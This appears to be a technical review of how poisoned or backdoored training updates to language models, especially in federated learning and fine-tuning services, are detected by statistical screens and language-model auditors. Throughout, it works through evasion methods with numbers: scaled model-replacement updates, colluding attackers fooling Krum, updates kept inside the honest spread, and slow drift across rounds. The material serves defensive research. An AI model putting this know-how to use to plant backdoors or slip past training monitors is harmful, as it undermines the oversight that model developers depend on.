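# Can Language Model Monitors Detect Poisoned or Manipulated Training Updates?

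## Training updates and the ways they are poisoned

A training update is a change to the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how the network turns an input into an output. An update can be as small as one training step or as large as a whole fine-tuning job, in which a developer trains a finished model further on specialised data. Whoever is responsible for the model has to accept the update, reject it or investigate. Some updates come from outsiders, such as phone users whose devices help to train a shared keyboard model, or customers who pay to adapt a company's model. Others come from an organisation's own training run on text written by strangers. In any of these cases, someone may have manipulated the update so that the new weights cause harm, and nobody can detect this by inspecting the weights one by one.

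The older way to check an update is a statistical screen, which accepts, rejects or down-weights it based on numerical features such as its size and direction. More recently, researchers have tried language model monitors, which judge an update from its numbers, a text description of it, the data used to produce it or the behaviour of the changed model.

### What an update consists of

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on its training examples. The gradient gives the slope of the loss for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. A basic training step moves each weight a little against its slope: w_new = w_old − ηg, where g is the gradient and η, the learning rate, scales the step.

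The weight difference is the weights after an update minus the weights before it. For a single basic step, it is −ηg. For a fine-tuning job, it is the sum of thousands of steps, so a reviewer who has only the weight difference can see the total change but not the steps that produced it.

The weight difference of a large model takes up as much space as the model itself. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *LoRA* by freezing the original weights and training a small addition to them. For a layer with a d × k weight matrix, they write the change as ΔW = BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. If d and k are both 12,288, a width found in GPT-3, and r is 4, the full matrix has about 151 million entries, while B and A together have about 98,000. By adapting only some of the matrices in this way, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores a fine-tuned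 GPT-3 from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

Such a file is a LoRA adapter. Training leaves the original weights fixed, so the adapter is a complete record of the change, which is convenient for a reviewer. But only the product BA of its two matrices affects the model. Doubling every entry of B and halving every entry of A changes the file without changing the model's behavior, so a check that examines A and B separately can flag a harmless update or miss a poisoned one.

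Federated learning is the setting in which engineers have had to think hardest about updates from strangers. Many clients compute updates on private data and a server combines them. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed it for phones, whose owners' messages and photos are too private or too large to upload. In each round the server sends the current weights to a random selection of clients. Each client trains on its own data and returns new weights, and the server takes their mean, counting each client in proportion to its number of training examples:

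w_new = Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is what client k returned, n_k is its number of examples, and n is the total number of examples. This is federated averaging, the basic aggregation rule (the formula a server uses to combine client updates into one).

Suppose a model has a single weight, currently 0.50, and three clients train it on 100, 300 and 600 examples. They return values of 0.60, 0.40 and 0.55. Averaging these in proportion to each client's number of examples gives a new weight of 0.1 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.40 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.51. The weight rises by only 0.01 because the second client's decrease offsets most of the other two clients' increases.

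Now suppose the smallest client wants the weight to end at 0.90. It has a tenth of the data, so it multiplies the change it wants, 0.40, by ten and returns 4.50. The server computes 0.45 + 0.12 + 0.33 = 0.90, the value the attacker chose. The result is exact because the honest changes happen to cancel, as one would roughly expect late in training. The attacker's change is also forty times as large as any honest one, and robust aggregation rules are designed largely to catch such outsized changes.

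### Poisoned data and poisoned weights

The client that returned 4.50 carried out model poisoning, in which the attacker directly submits a tampered weight change. In data poisoning, the attacker tampers with the training data instead, and honest training then produces the harmful update. Papers define these categories slightly differently. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by whether the attacker alters the training procedure. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences in federated learning, adds a hybrid class for attackers who tamper with both data and training.

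The distinction determines where a reviewer should look for evidence. An update from poisoned data is the product of ordinary training, so its size and direction may well be ordinary too, and the best evidence is probably in the data. An attacker who tampers with an update directly can set its numbers to anything, and there may be no dataset to examine.

Direct tampering is also the more powerful of the two, at least in the experiments that introduced it. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) describes a method called model replacement, which scales up a malicious update much as in the example above. On a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker using this method needed to control 8 of them to make the model produce a chosen word half the time, while an attacker who only poisoned the data needed 400. In other tests, one attacker taking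 part in one round was enough to plant the behaviour completely.

It is less clear how often anyone could do this in practice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) rates model replacement as highly effective but less realistic in working systems than a slower attack, in which malicious clients send poisoned updates over many rounds. However, later honest training can erase what a lone attacker put in through the slower attack. A defender has to plan for both a single enormous update and a long series of modest ones.

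Attackers also differ in their goals, and some want to wreck the model. Zhang and colleagues describe sign flipping, in which a client reverses its honest gradient, and may also enlarge it, to move the model towards higher loss. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that routine accuracy measurements usually reveal this kind of damage, and that causing it in federated learning tends to require control of a large percentage of the clients.

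A backdoor is a harmful behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The trigger may be a meaningless string such as "cf", a style of sentence, or a feature that occurs naturally in inputs. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that labels every purple car a bird. Researchers therefore report two numbers for a backdoored model. The attack success rate is how often the trigger produces the intended behaviour, and clean performance is how well the model does on inputs without the trigger. A competent attacker keeps both high, so the model still passes accuracy tests that a wrecked model would fail.

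There is also a theoretical reason to expect detection to be difficult. NIST cites work showing that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data. If a classifier has learned to associate purple cars with birds, only the attacker's purpose makes that pattern malicious. Every detector in this field therefore relies on some assumption about how attacks differ from honest training, even if its designers don't state it.

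NIST considers poisoning hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training, and it lists few documented cases. Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay within a day of its release in 2016. Spammers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's filter. Attackers submitted near-copies of a ransomware family to VirusTotal, a malware-sharing service, so that its classifier would mislabel the family. All three were data poisoning attacks on systems that kept updating on whatever the public sent them.

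### What the defender can inspect

The operator of a federated server can see many clients' updates but none of their data. Comparing the updates can reveal outliers, but it is an imperfect guide because clients' data differ, so their honest updates differ too. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Federated Large Language Models*, judge that these differences harm large language models more than the smaller models of earlier federated learning. They also find that clients mostly fine-tune, since few could help to train a language model from scratch, and that many methods have clients send small modules such as LoRA adapters. With these methods, the server receives a set of small files that may reflect quite different tasks.

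Some systems use secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the combined result and not the individual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that this also protects the attacker, because the server can neither spot an anomalous update nor trace it to a client. Any method that inspects client updates one at a time, whether with a formula or a language model, therefore requires the operator to give up this protection or find a substitute. *FedReason* (2026), for example, gives a language model access to each client's weights so that it can write the program that combines them.

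A company that sells fine-tuning is in nearly the opposite position. The customer uploads a dataset and the company does the training, so it holds the data and the model from before and after training. Because the customer can't submit doctored weights, the main threat is data poisoning. But the company lacks a large set of similar updates to compare. One customer's job may teach a model Kashmiri and the next may teach it about proteins, so neither is much help in judging the other.

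Microsoft describes two checks in its Azure service. The first screens the uploaded data for harmful content and stops the job if it finds too much. The second tests the trained model for harmful responses before the customer can deploy it. If the data fail, the customer pays nothing and receives a message naming the categories of harm. This presumably lets an attacker revise the dataset and try again for free.

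Inspecting individual training examples and testing the finished model can both miss an attack. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) assembled fine-tuning attacks in which each training example looks harmless on its own. In several of these attacks, the finished model misbehaves only when the user writes in a secret cipher or includes a trigger.

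OpenAI is phasing out its fine-tuning service, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never used it lost the ability to start in May 2026, and the remaining active customers will be unable to create new jobs from January 6, 2027. Other providers still offer fine-tuning. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers both full and LoRA fine-tuning of models such as Llama 3.1.

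A laboratory that trains its own model can inspect the data, the code, every gradient and every saved copy of the weights, but the volume makes this difficult. *Grouped Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) reports an experiment in model design that trained a model with 69 billion weights on 5.0 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), split into about 610 million sequences of 8,192 tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, one person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 28,000 years to read it all.

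The poison is also more dilute than in the other settings, because each training step averages the gradient over a batch of many sequences, and a malicious document contributes only a small part of an otherwise benign update. A suspicious update can be traced to a batch rather than to a client, as it can in federated learning, and the culprit might be a web page's author, a data supplier or an employee. NIST notes that someone with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on.

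### How to score a monitor

The detection rate is the share of malicious updates that a monitor flags, and the false positive rate is the share of honest updates that it flags. Neither rate means much alone, since a monitor that flags every update has a perfect detection rate. Most monitors give each update a score and flag those that score above a threshold the operator chooses. Lowering the threshold raises both rates.

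Researchers often compare monitors without fixing a threshold by reporting the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots detection rate against false positive rate. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen malicious update scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Suppose two malicious updates score 9 and 4, and three honest ones score 7, 3 and 2. The malicious update scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. But an operator who tolerates no false alarms must set the threshold above 7, which catches only one of the two attacks.

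The gap between the two kinds of measure is large enough in practice to change which monitor looks best. Egler and colleagues gave a language model different sets of tools with which to audit fine-tuning jobs:

| Tools available to the auditing model | Detection at 0% false positives | Detection at 1% false positives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| View the dataset | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| View the dataset, question both models, run a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
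| The same, plus summaries of the whole dataset and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

Viewing only the dataset gives a respectable AUROC but misses more than three-quarters of attacks at a 1% false positive rate. The largest of the three tool sets has the worst AUROC but the best detection rate at 1%. The detection rate at a tolerable false positive rate is more useful than AUROC for deciding about real updates, but it is also fragile. Each row rests on 100 audits of honest jobs, 20 for each of five models, so the difference between the 0% and 1% columns is a single audit.

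All these rates describe only the attacks that the researchers tested. An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it, can succeed more often. As early as 2018, Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained malicious updates to evade anomaly detectors.

The two questions about language model monitors are whether they catch attacks that statistics miss and whether they open new ways to be fooled. They could plausibly catch such attacks, because what makes an update harmful is often its meaning, which a formula for size and direction does not measure. But when a monitor reads a customer's dataset, the attacker may have written the text, and Egler and colleagues raise the possibility of training documents whose only purpose is to distract the auditor.

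## Comparing updates by size and direction

Statistical screens need far less computation than language model monitors, and an attacker cannot mislead them with text. They treat an update as an arrow in a space with one axis for each weight. The update's size is usually its Euclidean norm, ‖u‖ = √(u₁² + u₂² + …). To compare the directions of two updates, a server computes their cosine, (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), where u · v is the sum of the products of matching entries. The cosine is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

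Suppose seven clients are training a model with a single weight. Five honest clients submit changes of 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, which average 1.02. Two malicious clients submit −3 each. The mean of all seven is −0.13, so the weight falls even though most clients submitted increases.

Giving some clients more weight than others does not solve this. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that if a server adds up updates with fixed nonzero weights, one attacker who knows the other updates can set the total to any value. A robust rule has to base an update's influence on a comparison with, for example, a size limit, the other clients' updates or an update the server computed itself.

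### Limits, medians and neighbours

Norm clipping shrinks any update whose size exceeds a limit C: u′ = u · min(1, C/‖u‖). Suppose the server sets C to 1.1, the median of the seven sizes. The honest 1.4 becomes 1.1, each −3 becomes −1.1, and the mean is 0.37. The weight now moves in the right direction, but only about a third as far as the honest updates alone would move it. The attackers would gain nothing by submitting −3,000 instead, but clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so each attacker can still submit the full −1.1 in every round. The rule assumes that honest updates are rarely much larger than C but makes no assumption about their direction.

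*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2018) analyses two rules that work on one weight at a time. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value submitted for each weight, which here is 0.9. The trimmed mean discards the k largest and k smallest values and averages the rest. With k = 2, it discards both malicious values along with the honest 1.1 and 1.4, and the remaining three average 0.87. Both results are below the honest mean because the malicious values are the lowest and shift the middle downwards, but making them more extreme would not shift it further.

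Their error bounds show how much influence attackers keep. Suppose there are n clients with N examples each, and a fraction α of the clients is malicious. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the error of the trimmed mean is

α/√N + 1/√(Nn)

The first term comes from the attack, and adding clients reduces it only if the malicious fraction falls. The second term is the sampling error that would remain if every client were honest, and it shrinks as more clients join. With 100 clients, 10,000 examples each and 10% of clients malicious, both terms equal 0.001. Raising the number of clients to 10,000 with the same malicious fraction cuts the second term to 0.0001 and leaves the first unchanged.

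The median's bound has an extra term of 1/N because the median of a skewed set of values differs from its mean. But the bound only requires honest gradients to have limited variance and skew, whereas the trimmed mean's bound also requires extreme values to be very rare. Both analyses assume that honest clients draw their data from the same distribution.

These guarantees weaken as models grow, because small errors in millions of weights add up to a large error. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (2022) considers the case where the server knows only that honest updates have a spread of at most σ in any direction. With a malicious fraction ε and d weights, the median and trimmed mean have an error of about σ√(εd), while the best achievable error is about σ√ε. For a LoRA adapter with 16.8 million trainable weights, √d is about 4,100.

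Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one client's complete update instead of mixing entries from several. Two colluding attackers can defeat one obvious version of this approach, which chooses the update with the smallest total squared distance to all the others. In the example, one attacker submits −30 and the other −4.15, which is exactly the mean of the resulting seven values. The mean minimises the sum of squared distances, so the server chooses −4.15.

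Krum avoids the trap by ignoring distant updates. If at most f of the n clients are malicious, the score of client i is

score(i) = Σ ‖V_i − V_j‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates V_j nearest to V_i

and the server adopts the update with the lowest score. With seven clients and f = 2, each update has three neighbours. The nearest to 0.9 are 0.7, 1.0 and 1.1, which give a score of 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.09. The other honest updates score between 0.11 and 0.50, and each −3 scores 28.9, so Krum picks 0.9. A malicious update has only one accomplice here, so at least two of its three neighbours are honest. It can win only by lying close to honest updates, which limits the damage it can do.

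Blanchard and colleagues prove that Krum works under three conditions:

- n must exceed 2f + 2.
- Honest updates must be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient.
- The true gradient must be larger than the typical distance of an honest update from it, multiplied by a factor that depends on n and f.

For seven clients and two attackers, that factor is about 7.3. The honest updates in the example have a standard deviation of 0.26, so the theorem applies only if the gradient exceeds 1.9. The gradient is about 1, so the theorem does not cover even this simple case, although Krum handles it well. Larger batches help by making honest updates more alike, but gradients shrink as a model converges, so the condition becomes harder to meet late in training.

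Krum also wastes the work of every client but one. Its common variant, Multi-Krum, averages several updates selected in the same way. Zhang and colleagues conclude that Krum, Multi-Krum and the median are all effective against crude attacks, such as sign flipping or submitting random noise. Malicious updates that lie within the spread of honest updates are much harder for these rules to exclude.

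### Trusted updates and clusters

All the rules that compare clients with one another fail once malicious clients are a majority. FLTrust, which Cao, Fang, Liu and Gong published in 2021, avoids this by giving the server a small clean dataset. In each round the server trains on this trusted reference data to produce its own update, g₀. It then gives each client's update g_i a trust score equal to its cosine with g₀, replacing negative values with zero. Finally, it rescales every client's update to the size of g₀ and takes an average weighted by trust:

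t_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g₀))

g = Σ t_i · (‖g₀‖ / ‖g_i‖) · g_i / Σ t_i

For example, suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 0). An honest client submits (4, 3), and two malicious clients submit (−3, 0) and (30, −40).

| Update | Size | Cosine with (1, 0) | Trust score | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest (4, 3) | 5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Malicious (−3, 0) | 3 | −1 | 0 | no influence |
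| Malicious (30, −40) | 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The plain mean of the three updates is about (10.3, −12.3), while FLTrust returns (0.71, 0). FLTrust discards the opposing update and removes the other attacker's size advantage. But any update within 90 degrees of the server's keeps some influence, so that attacker still cancels the honest client's entire contribution to the second weight.

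The seven-client example has only one weight, so every cosine is 1 or −1. FLTrust excludes both attackers and rescales each honest update to match the server's, so the result is the server's update. Li, Park and colleagues (2026) point out in *FedLNS* that FLTrust relies on representative server data. If the reference data are in English and an honest client trains on Kashmiri, the cosine may be close to zero, and the client's update will then have almost no effect on the result.

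FLAME, which Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues published in 2022, needs no reference data. *FedGraph* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes FLAME's three steps. The server first groups updates by direction with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters and marks isolated points as outliers, and drops the outliers. It then clips the remaining updates to the median size. Finally, it adds Gaussian noise to their mean to weaken any remaining backdoor. In the seven-client example, the first step removes both −3s. Clipping at 1.1 turns 1.4 into 1.1, and the mean before noise is 0.96. FLAME therefore assumes that most clients are honest and that honest updates point in broadly similar directions.

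Adding enough noise to remove backdoors can also damage the model. When Chen and colleagues applied only FLAME's noise step to a language model, one backdoor still worked on 87% of prompts containing its trigger. Much heavier noise from a standard privacy method stopped all five backdoors they tried, but the model then produced gibberish.

### Screens designed for language models

Several of the older rules do poorly on language models. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) simulated ten clients fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA, seven on ordinary chat logs and three on harmful questions and answers. They then used pattern matching to score the safety of the model's responses to harmful requests. The score was 90.8 when all clients were honest and 51.7 when three were malicious and the server used plain averaging. Multi-Krum raised it to 60.2 and FLAME to 52.5, while the trimmed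 mean gave 51.5. With a different set of chat logs, Multi-Krum and FLAME did worse than plain averaging.

However, this comparison puts the older rules at a disadvantage, because the server sampled only three clients per round and Krum's guarantee requires at least five to tolerate one attacker. With three malicious clients among ten, a random sample of three has a malicious majority about 18% of the time, and rules that rely on an honest majority can't be expected to work in those rounds.

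Safe-FedLLM learns from labelled attacks instead. Before federated training begins, the operator simulates honest and malicious clients and records how the LoRA B matrices in the model's first layer change. Dividing these changes by their overall size leaves only a direction, x. A linear probe, in this case logistic regression, then computes a score between 0 and 1:

s = σ(a · x + c)

Training on the labelled updates determines a and c, and the function σ maps any number into that range. An update with a score of 0.8 or more counts as malicious.

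Tao and colleagues tested three ways of using the probe. The step-level version scores each of a client's ten local training steps, and the client-level version scores only the final update. In the shadow-level version, each client trains a second adapter that is used only for inspection and never enters the shared model. If the probe flags a share ρ of its steps, the server multiplies the client's weight in the average by (1 − ρ)⁷, so a client with half its steps flagged keeps less than 1% of its weight. The shadow-level version kept the safety score at 91.9, slightly above the score with no attackers.

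The probe's main weakness is how closely the operator must match the conditions under which it was trained:

- **Starting values.** Every client must start its adapter from the same random values that the operator used when training the probe. The gradient for B depends on A, so two clients with identical data but different starting values for A will produce different changes in B.
- **Base model.** A probe for one model may generalise poorly to another, and the operator may have to retrain it.
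- **Drift.** As the shared model changes, so do honest updates, and the probe becomes less precise. The step-level and client-level versions therefore stop revising each client's weight after 20 of the 100 rounds. A client could presumably train honestly until then and attack afterwards at full weight.

The shadow-level version handles drift better, but it doubles GPU memory use from 20.6 to 41.2 gigabytes. It also runs on the client's own machine, so an attacker who controlled the software could train the shadow adapter on clean data and the real one on harmful data. The attackers in these experiments only poisoned their data.

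FedLNS does not need labelled attacks. It examines only the normalisation layers, small components that rescale the values passing through a network. The server stores the latest change to these layers from every client it has seen. For each parameter, it computes the median m of the stored values and their median distance from m, called d. It then expresses each client's new value s as z = (s − m)/d. If the seven updates in the running example were changes to one of these parameters, m would be 0.9 and d would be 0.2. The honest update of 1.4 would have a z of 2.5, and each update of −3 would have a z of −19.5.

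A client's deviation is the median of |z| across all its normalisation parameters. The server then tests whether one or two bell-shaped clusters better describe the current round's clients, penalising the two-cluster fit for its extra complexity. If two fit better, it keeps the cluster with the lower deviation.

Storing past updates makes the screen less dependent on who happens to take part in a round. Li and colleagues simulated 200 clients, of whom up to 80 were malicious, and sampled 20 per round. With 80 attackers, malicious clients would outnumber honest ones in about 12% of rounds, yet they would probably still be a minority of the stored updates. The malicious clients trained on random words in place of the correct ones. The researchers measured the damage to a GPT-style model by the increase in perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text less well:

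| Rule | Increase in perplexity when 40% of clients are malicious |
|---|---|
| FedLNS | 2.8% |
| FLAME | 15.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 16.7% |
| Median | 18.0% |
| Plain averaging | 28.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.1% |
| Norm clipping | 48.3% |

This margin is impressive, but the attack was crude and the models were weak. Even without attackers, the GPT-style model had a perplexity of about 1,250, which is roughly the uncertainty of choosing at random among 1,250 words. The paper measures the quality of the final model rather than detection or false positive rates, so it is unclear how many honest clients FedLNS excludes. It also doesn't test attackers who deliberately imitate honest changes to the normalisation layers. Standard LoRA training freezes those layers, so a server that receives only LoRA adapters would have no changes to measure.

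FedGraph builds on Chen and colleagues' finding, opposite to FLAME's, that honest updates to a language model scatter widely while malicious clients who share a goal submit very similar ones. A screen that removes isolated updates may therefore exclude honest clients and keep the attackers. In tests where four of ten clients tried to plant a backdoor in a Llama 2 model, FLAME removed a much larger share of honest updates than of malicious ones.

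FedGraph therefore uses the pattern of similarities between updates. The server links two clients if the cosine between their updates exceeds 0.8. It then measures how many links each client has, how often the client lies on the shortest path between two others, and how close it is to the rest of the graph. The server uses HDBSCAN to look for a cluster of clients with similar measurements that contains more than half of all clients, and discards everyone outside it. In one round, the six honest clients had no links, while each of the four attackers was linked to the other three. The honest clients formed the majority cluster because their measurements were identical, even though their updates had little in common.

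This also suggests why a lone attacker is hard to catch. With no accomplice to resemble, it can look exactly like an isolated honest client. The table compares FedGraph's detection rates with those of FLAME in the same experiments, and with Tao and colleagues' results for Safe-FedLLM:

| Screen | Attack | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-FedLLM, step-level | Harmful training data, 3 of 10 clients | 98–100% | 4.8–11.8% |
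| Safe-FedLLM, client-level | Harmful training data, 3 of 10 clients | 100% | 2.5–7.5% |
| Safe-FedLLM, shadow-level | Harmful training data, 3 of 10 clients | 100% | 0% |
| FedGraph | Backdoors, 4 of 10 clients | 95.5% | 2.3% |
| FedGraph | Backdoors, 1 of 10 clients | 30–40% | 7.8–14.4% |
| FLAME | Backdoors, 4 of 10 clients | 19.0% | 49.5% |

The rates for Safe-FedLLM rest on small samples. The client-level rate of 2.5% is consistent with one false alarm among 40 honest updates, all from the same seven clients. The probe also learned from the same kinds of harmful data it had to detect, so these results are weak evidence of how well it would detect unfamiliar attacks.

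FedGraph's low detection rate for a lone attacker is less serious because one client in ten is a weak attacker. Without any defence, a lone attacker's backdoor worked on about 10% of prompts containing the trigger, averaged over five kinds of attack, though the most effective kind reached 37%. Three attackers were sometimes a bigger problem. In one backdoor attack with three attackers, FedGraph caught only 17% of the malicious updates, and the trigger worked 34% of the time with FedGraph in place.

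Chen and colleagues state that FedGraph reduces attack success to below 10%, but in attacks that made the model mislabel the sentiment of sentences, the rate remained between 29% and 50%. The rate was about as high without the trigger, so much of this is probably ordinary error rather than a surviving backdoor. They also argue that using fewer clients or less poison makes an attack harder to detect but weaker. They did not test attackers who deliberately make their updates differ from one another.

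With 50 clients, FedGraph made each training round about 20% longer, and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of clients. *Byzantine-Resilient Federated Large Language Model via Hypergraph Message Passing* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to links that join several updates at once, and reports a 1.2% improvement in accuracy over existing defences.

### Choosing a rule

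The operator should first check how many clients take part in each round, since the total number enrolled can be misleading. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 clients to tolerate f attackers, which means 5 clients for one attacker and 23 for ten. The median and trimmed mean need an honest majority. If the server samples clients at random, the operator should choose f for a round with unusually many attackers rather than an average one. A company that reviews fine-tuning jobs one at a time is left with a fixed size limit, a trusted update or a probe trained on labelled examples.

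Setting f close to half the clients is also risky. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) analyses a slight variant of Krum and bounds the squared distance between the variant's output and the honest mean. The bound is the average squared distance of honest updates from their mean, multiplied by 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)). With n = 100 clients, the multiplier is 6.75 for f = 10 attackers, 18 for f = 40 and 153 for f = 49.

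The bound is proportional to the spread of the honest updates, so differences among the clients' data matter even when attackers are few. If the two clients that submitted −3 were honest speakers of a minority language, the seven numbers would be the same, and the median, the trimmed mean and Krum would suppress those clients just as they suppress attackers. When clients' data are similar, the median is a sensible default because it needs no estimate of f, and Multi-Krum is an alternative if the operator can bound f. When the data differ, comparing clients only with others doing similar work should help, provided each group still has an honest majority.

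FedGraph's design allows for honest updates that differ from one another, but it works less well when the differences are large. When Chen and colleagues made the data vary extremely between clients, average detection fell to 85% and false positives rose to 5%. For one backdoor, triggered by the year 2024 in the prompt, detection fell to 56% and false positives reached 15%.

Trusted reference data are most valuable when attackers might be a majority, because FLTrust scores each client independently of the others. The data must cover the honest clients' tasks, and the server has to run its own training in every round. An operator that also has examples of the expected attack can train a probe like Safe-FedLLM's, but it must control how clients initialise their adapters and retrain the probe for each new base model.

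## What size and direction cannot reveal

Suppose the two attackers in the seven-client example submit 0.7 instead of −3, matching the lowest honest update. The server receives 0.7 three times, followed by 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. None of these values looks unusual, and any rule that excluded the attackers' updates for their value would also exclude the identical honest one. The average of all seven updates is about 0.93, compared with 1.02 for the honest updates alone.

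| Rule | Result with two updates of −3 | Result with two updates of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain mean | −0.13 | 0.93 |
| Median | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Krum | 0.90 | 0.70 |

Krum now selects 0.7. Each update of 0.7 has two identical neighbours and a third at 0.9, so its score is 0.04, compared with 0.09 for the update Krum selected before. The plain mean, which the values of −3 ruined, is now closer to the honest average than the result of any of the robust rules.

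Tampering that stays within the range of honest updates passes the rules, but it also achieves much less. Even Krum moves the weight in the right direction, about two-thirds as far as the honest clients would have. An attacker who wants a larger effect in one round has to go outside that range, where the rules start to work.

### The limit set by honest variation

*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average malicious update and the average honest one. It argues that any screen that accepts at least one update will also accept a backdoored update if the deviation is small enough. The argument is informal and doesn't give that threshold for any particular screen.

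Shifts that stay within a per-round limit can still add up over many rounds. Late in training, the honest updates to a weight may scatter around zero. A shift of 0.3 per round would then move the weight steadily in the attacker's direction, unless honest training pulled it back.

*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (Behfar and Mortier, 2026) tests a detector that compares models instead of clients. The server trains three copies of a small language model on different random samples of clients and raises an alarm if the copies diverge. The paper shows that the expected squared gap between two copies after one round is proportional to the variance of all the updates, including malicious ones. In the seven-client example, two updates of −3 multiply that variance by about 62, but two updates of 0.7 raise it by only a tenth. In simulations with 100 clients,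 the detector's AUROC was roughly 0.65 to 0.9 against backdoors, depending on the experiment. It was 0.3 to 0.45 against attacks that drift slowly, which is worse than guessing.

When clients' data differ, attackers can shift the result further without standing out. Suppose the honest updates were 0.1, 0.6, 1.0, 1.4 and 2.0. They still average 1.02, but the attackers can now submit 0.1 without standing out. The median falls to 0.6, and Krum selects 0.1, about a tenth of the honest average.

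In the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, one attack keeps each malicious update about as close to the honest updates as the honest updates are to one another. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, average accuracy across the defences under this attack was 88% or 91%, depending on the training algorithm, when clients had similar data. When their data differed, it fell to 26% or 25%, although without an attack it would have stayed above 90%. The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

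Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, proposed bucketing, a remedy that takes little computation. The server shuffles the updates into small groups, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the averages, which usually differ less than the individual updates. But *Fixing by Mixing* proves that an unlucky shuffle may not reduce the spread at all, and that grouping can increase the share of contaminated inputs. If two of ten clients are malicious and the server groups clients in pairs, the two may be in different pairs and contaminate two of the five averages. In the benchmark, bucketing did worse than no defence. Its average accuracy on MNIST under model poisoning was 38.5%, against 62.4% for plain averaging.

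Backdoors can stay below the detection threshold more easily than attempts to wreck a model, because they can leave most of what the weights encode nearly unchanged. *INDEXGUARD* (Dogani, İşler and Laoutaris, 2026) simulated ten clients fine-tuning Llama 2 7B with LoRA to classify news articles. Two clients inserted a trigger into 5% of their examples, or about 1% of all the training data if the clients' datasets were equal in size. Over 30 rounds, the backdoor's success rate approached 100% while accuracy on clean articles held steady.

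Dogani and colleagues' own screen uses the positions in each client's adapter that changed most, rather than the size or direction of the update. Each client reports only those positions, and the server looks for a minority of clients whose lists overlap unusually. Attackers' lists overlap only slightly more than honest clients' lists. In one test, pairs of attackers shared 28% to 41% of their positions, and pairs of honest clients shared 24% to 33%. Clustering still classified at least 98% of clients correctly in the standard tests, though a monitor that flagged nobody would have scored 80%, since 24 of the 30 clients were honest. When clients' data differed most, accuracy fell to 97% for the backdoor that was hardest to detect. The signal depends on attackers sharing a trigger, so it should be weakest for a lone attacker. A client could also misreport its positions unless the server required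 a cryptographic proof.

### How serious the gap is in practice

Researchers have disagreed about this for years. *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019) made an early pessimistic case. In its experiments, the honest clients all drew data from the same distribution, which should keep the spread of their updates narrow, and the attackers kept their own updates within that spread. With a fifth of the clients malicious, a CIFAR-10 classifier lost 66% of its accuracy under Krum, 45% under the trimmed mean, and 52% under Bulyan, which applies Krum repeatedly and then a form of trimmed mean. Plain averaging did best, with a loss of 28%, because it diluted the malicious updates among the honest ones.

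The results for backdoors were similar. With 12 of 51 clients malicious, a backdoor worked on 81% of triggered images under the trimmed mean, 84% under Bulyan and 95% under Krum, but on only 7% under plain averaging. A screen is still worth using, because when Baruch and colleagues allowed larger changes in a test on MNIST, the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging.

Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) replied in *Back to the Drawing Board* that such experiments give the attacker far too many clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They consider 0.1% a realistic ceiling for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the devices. Even 0.01% of Gboard would be 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million at their estimate of $25 each.

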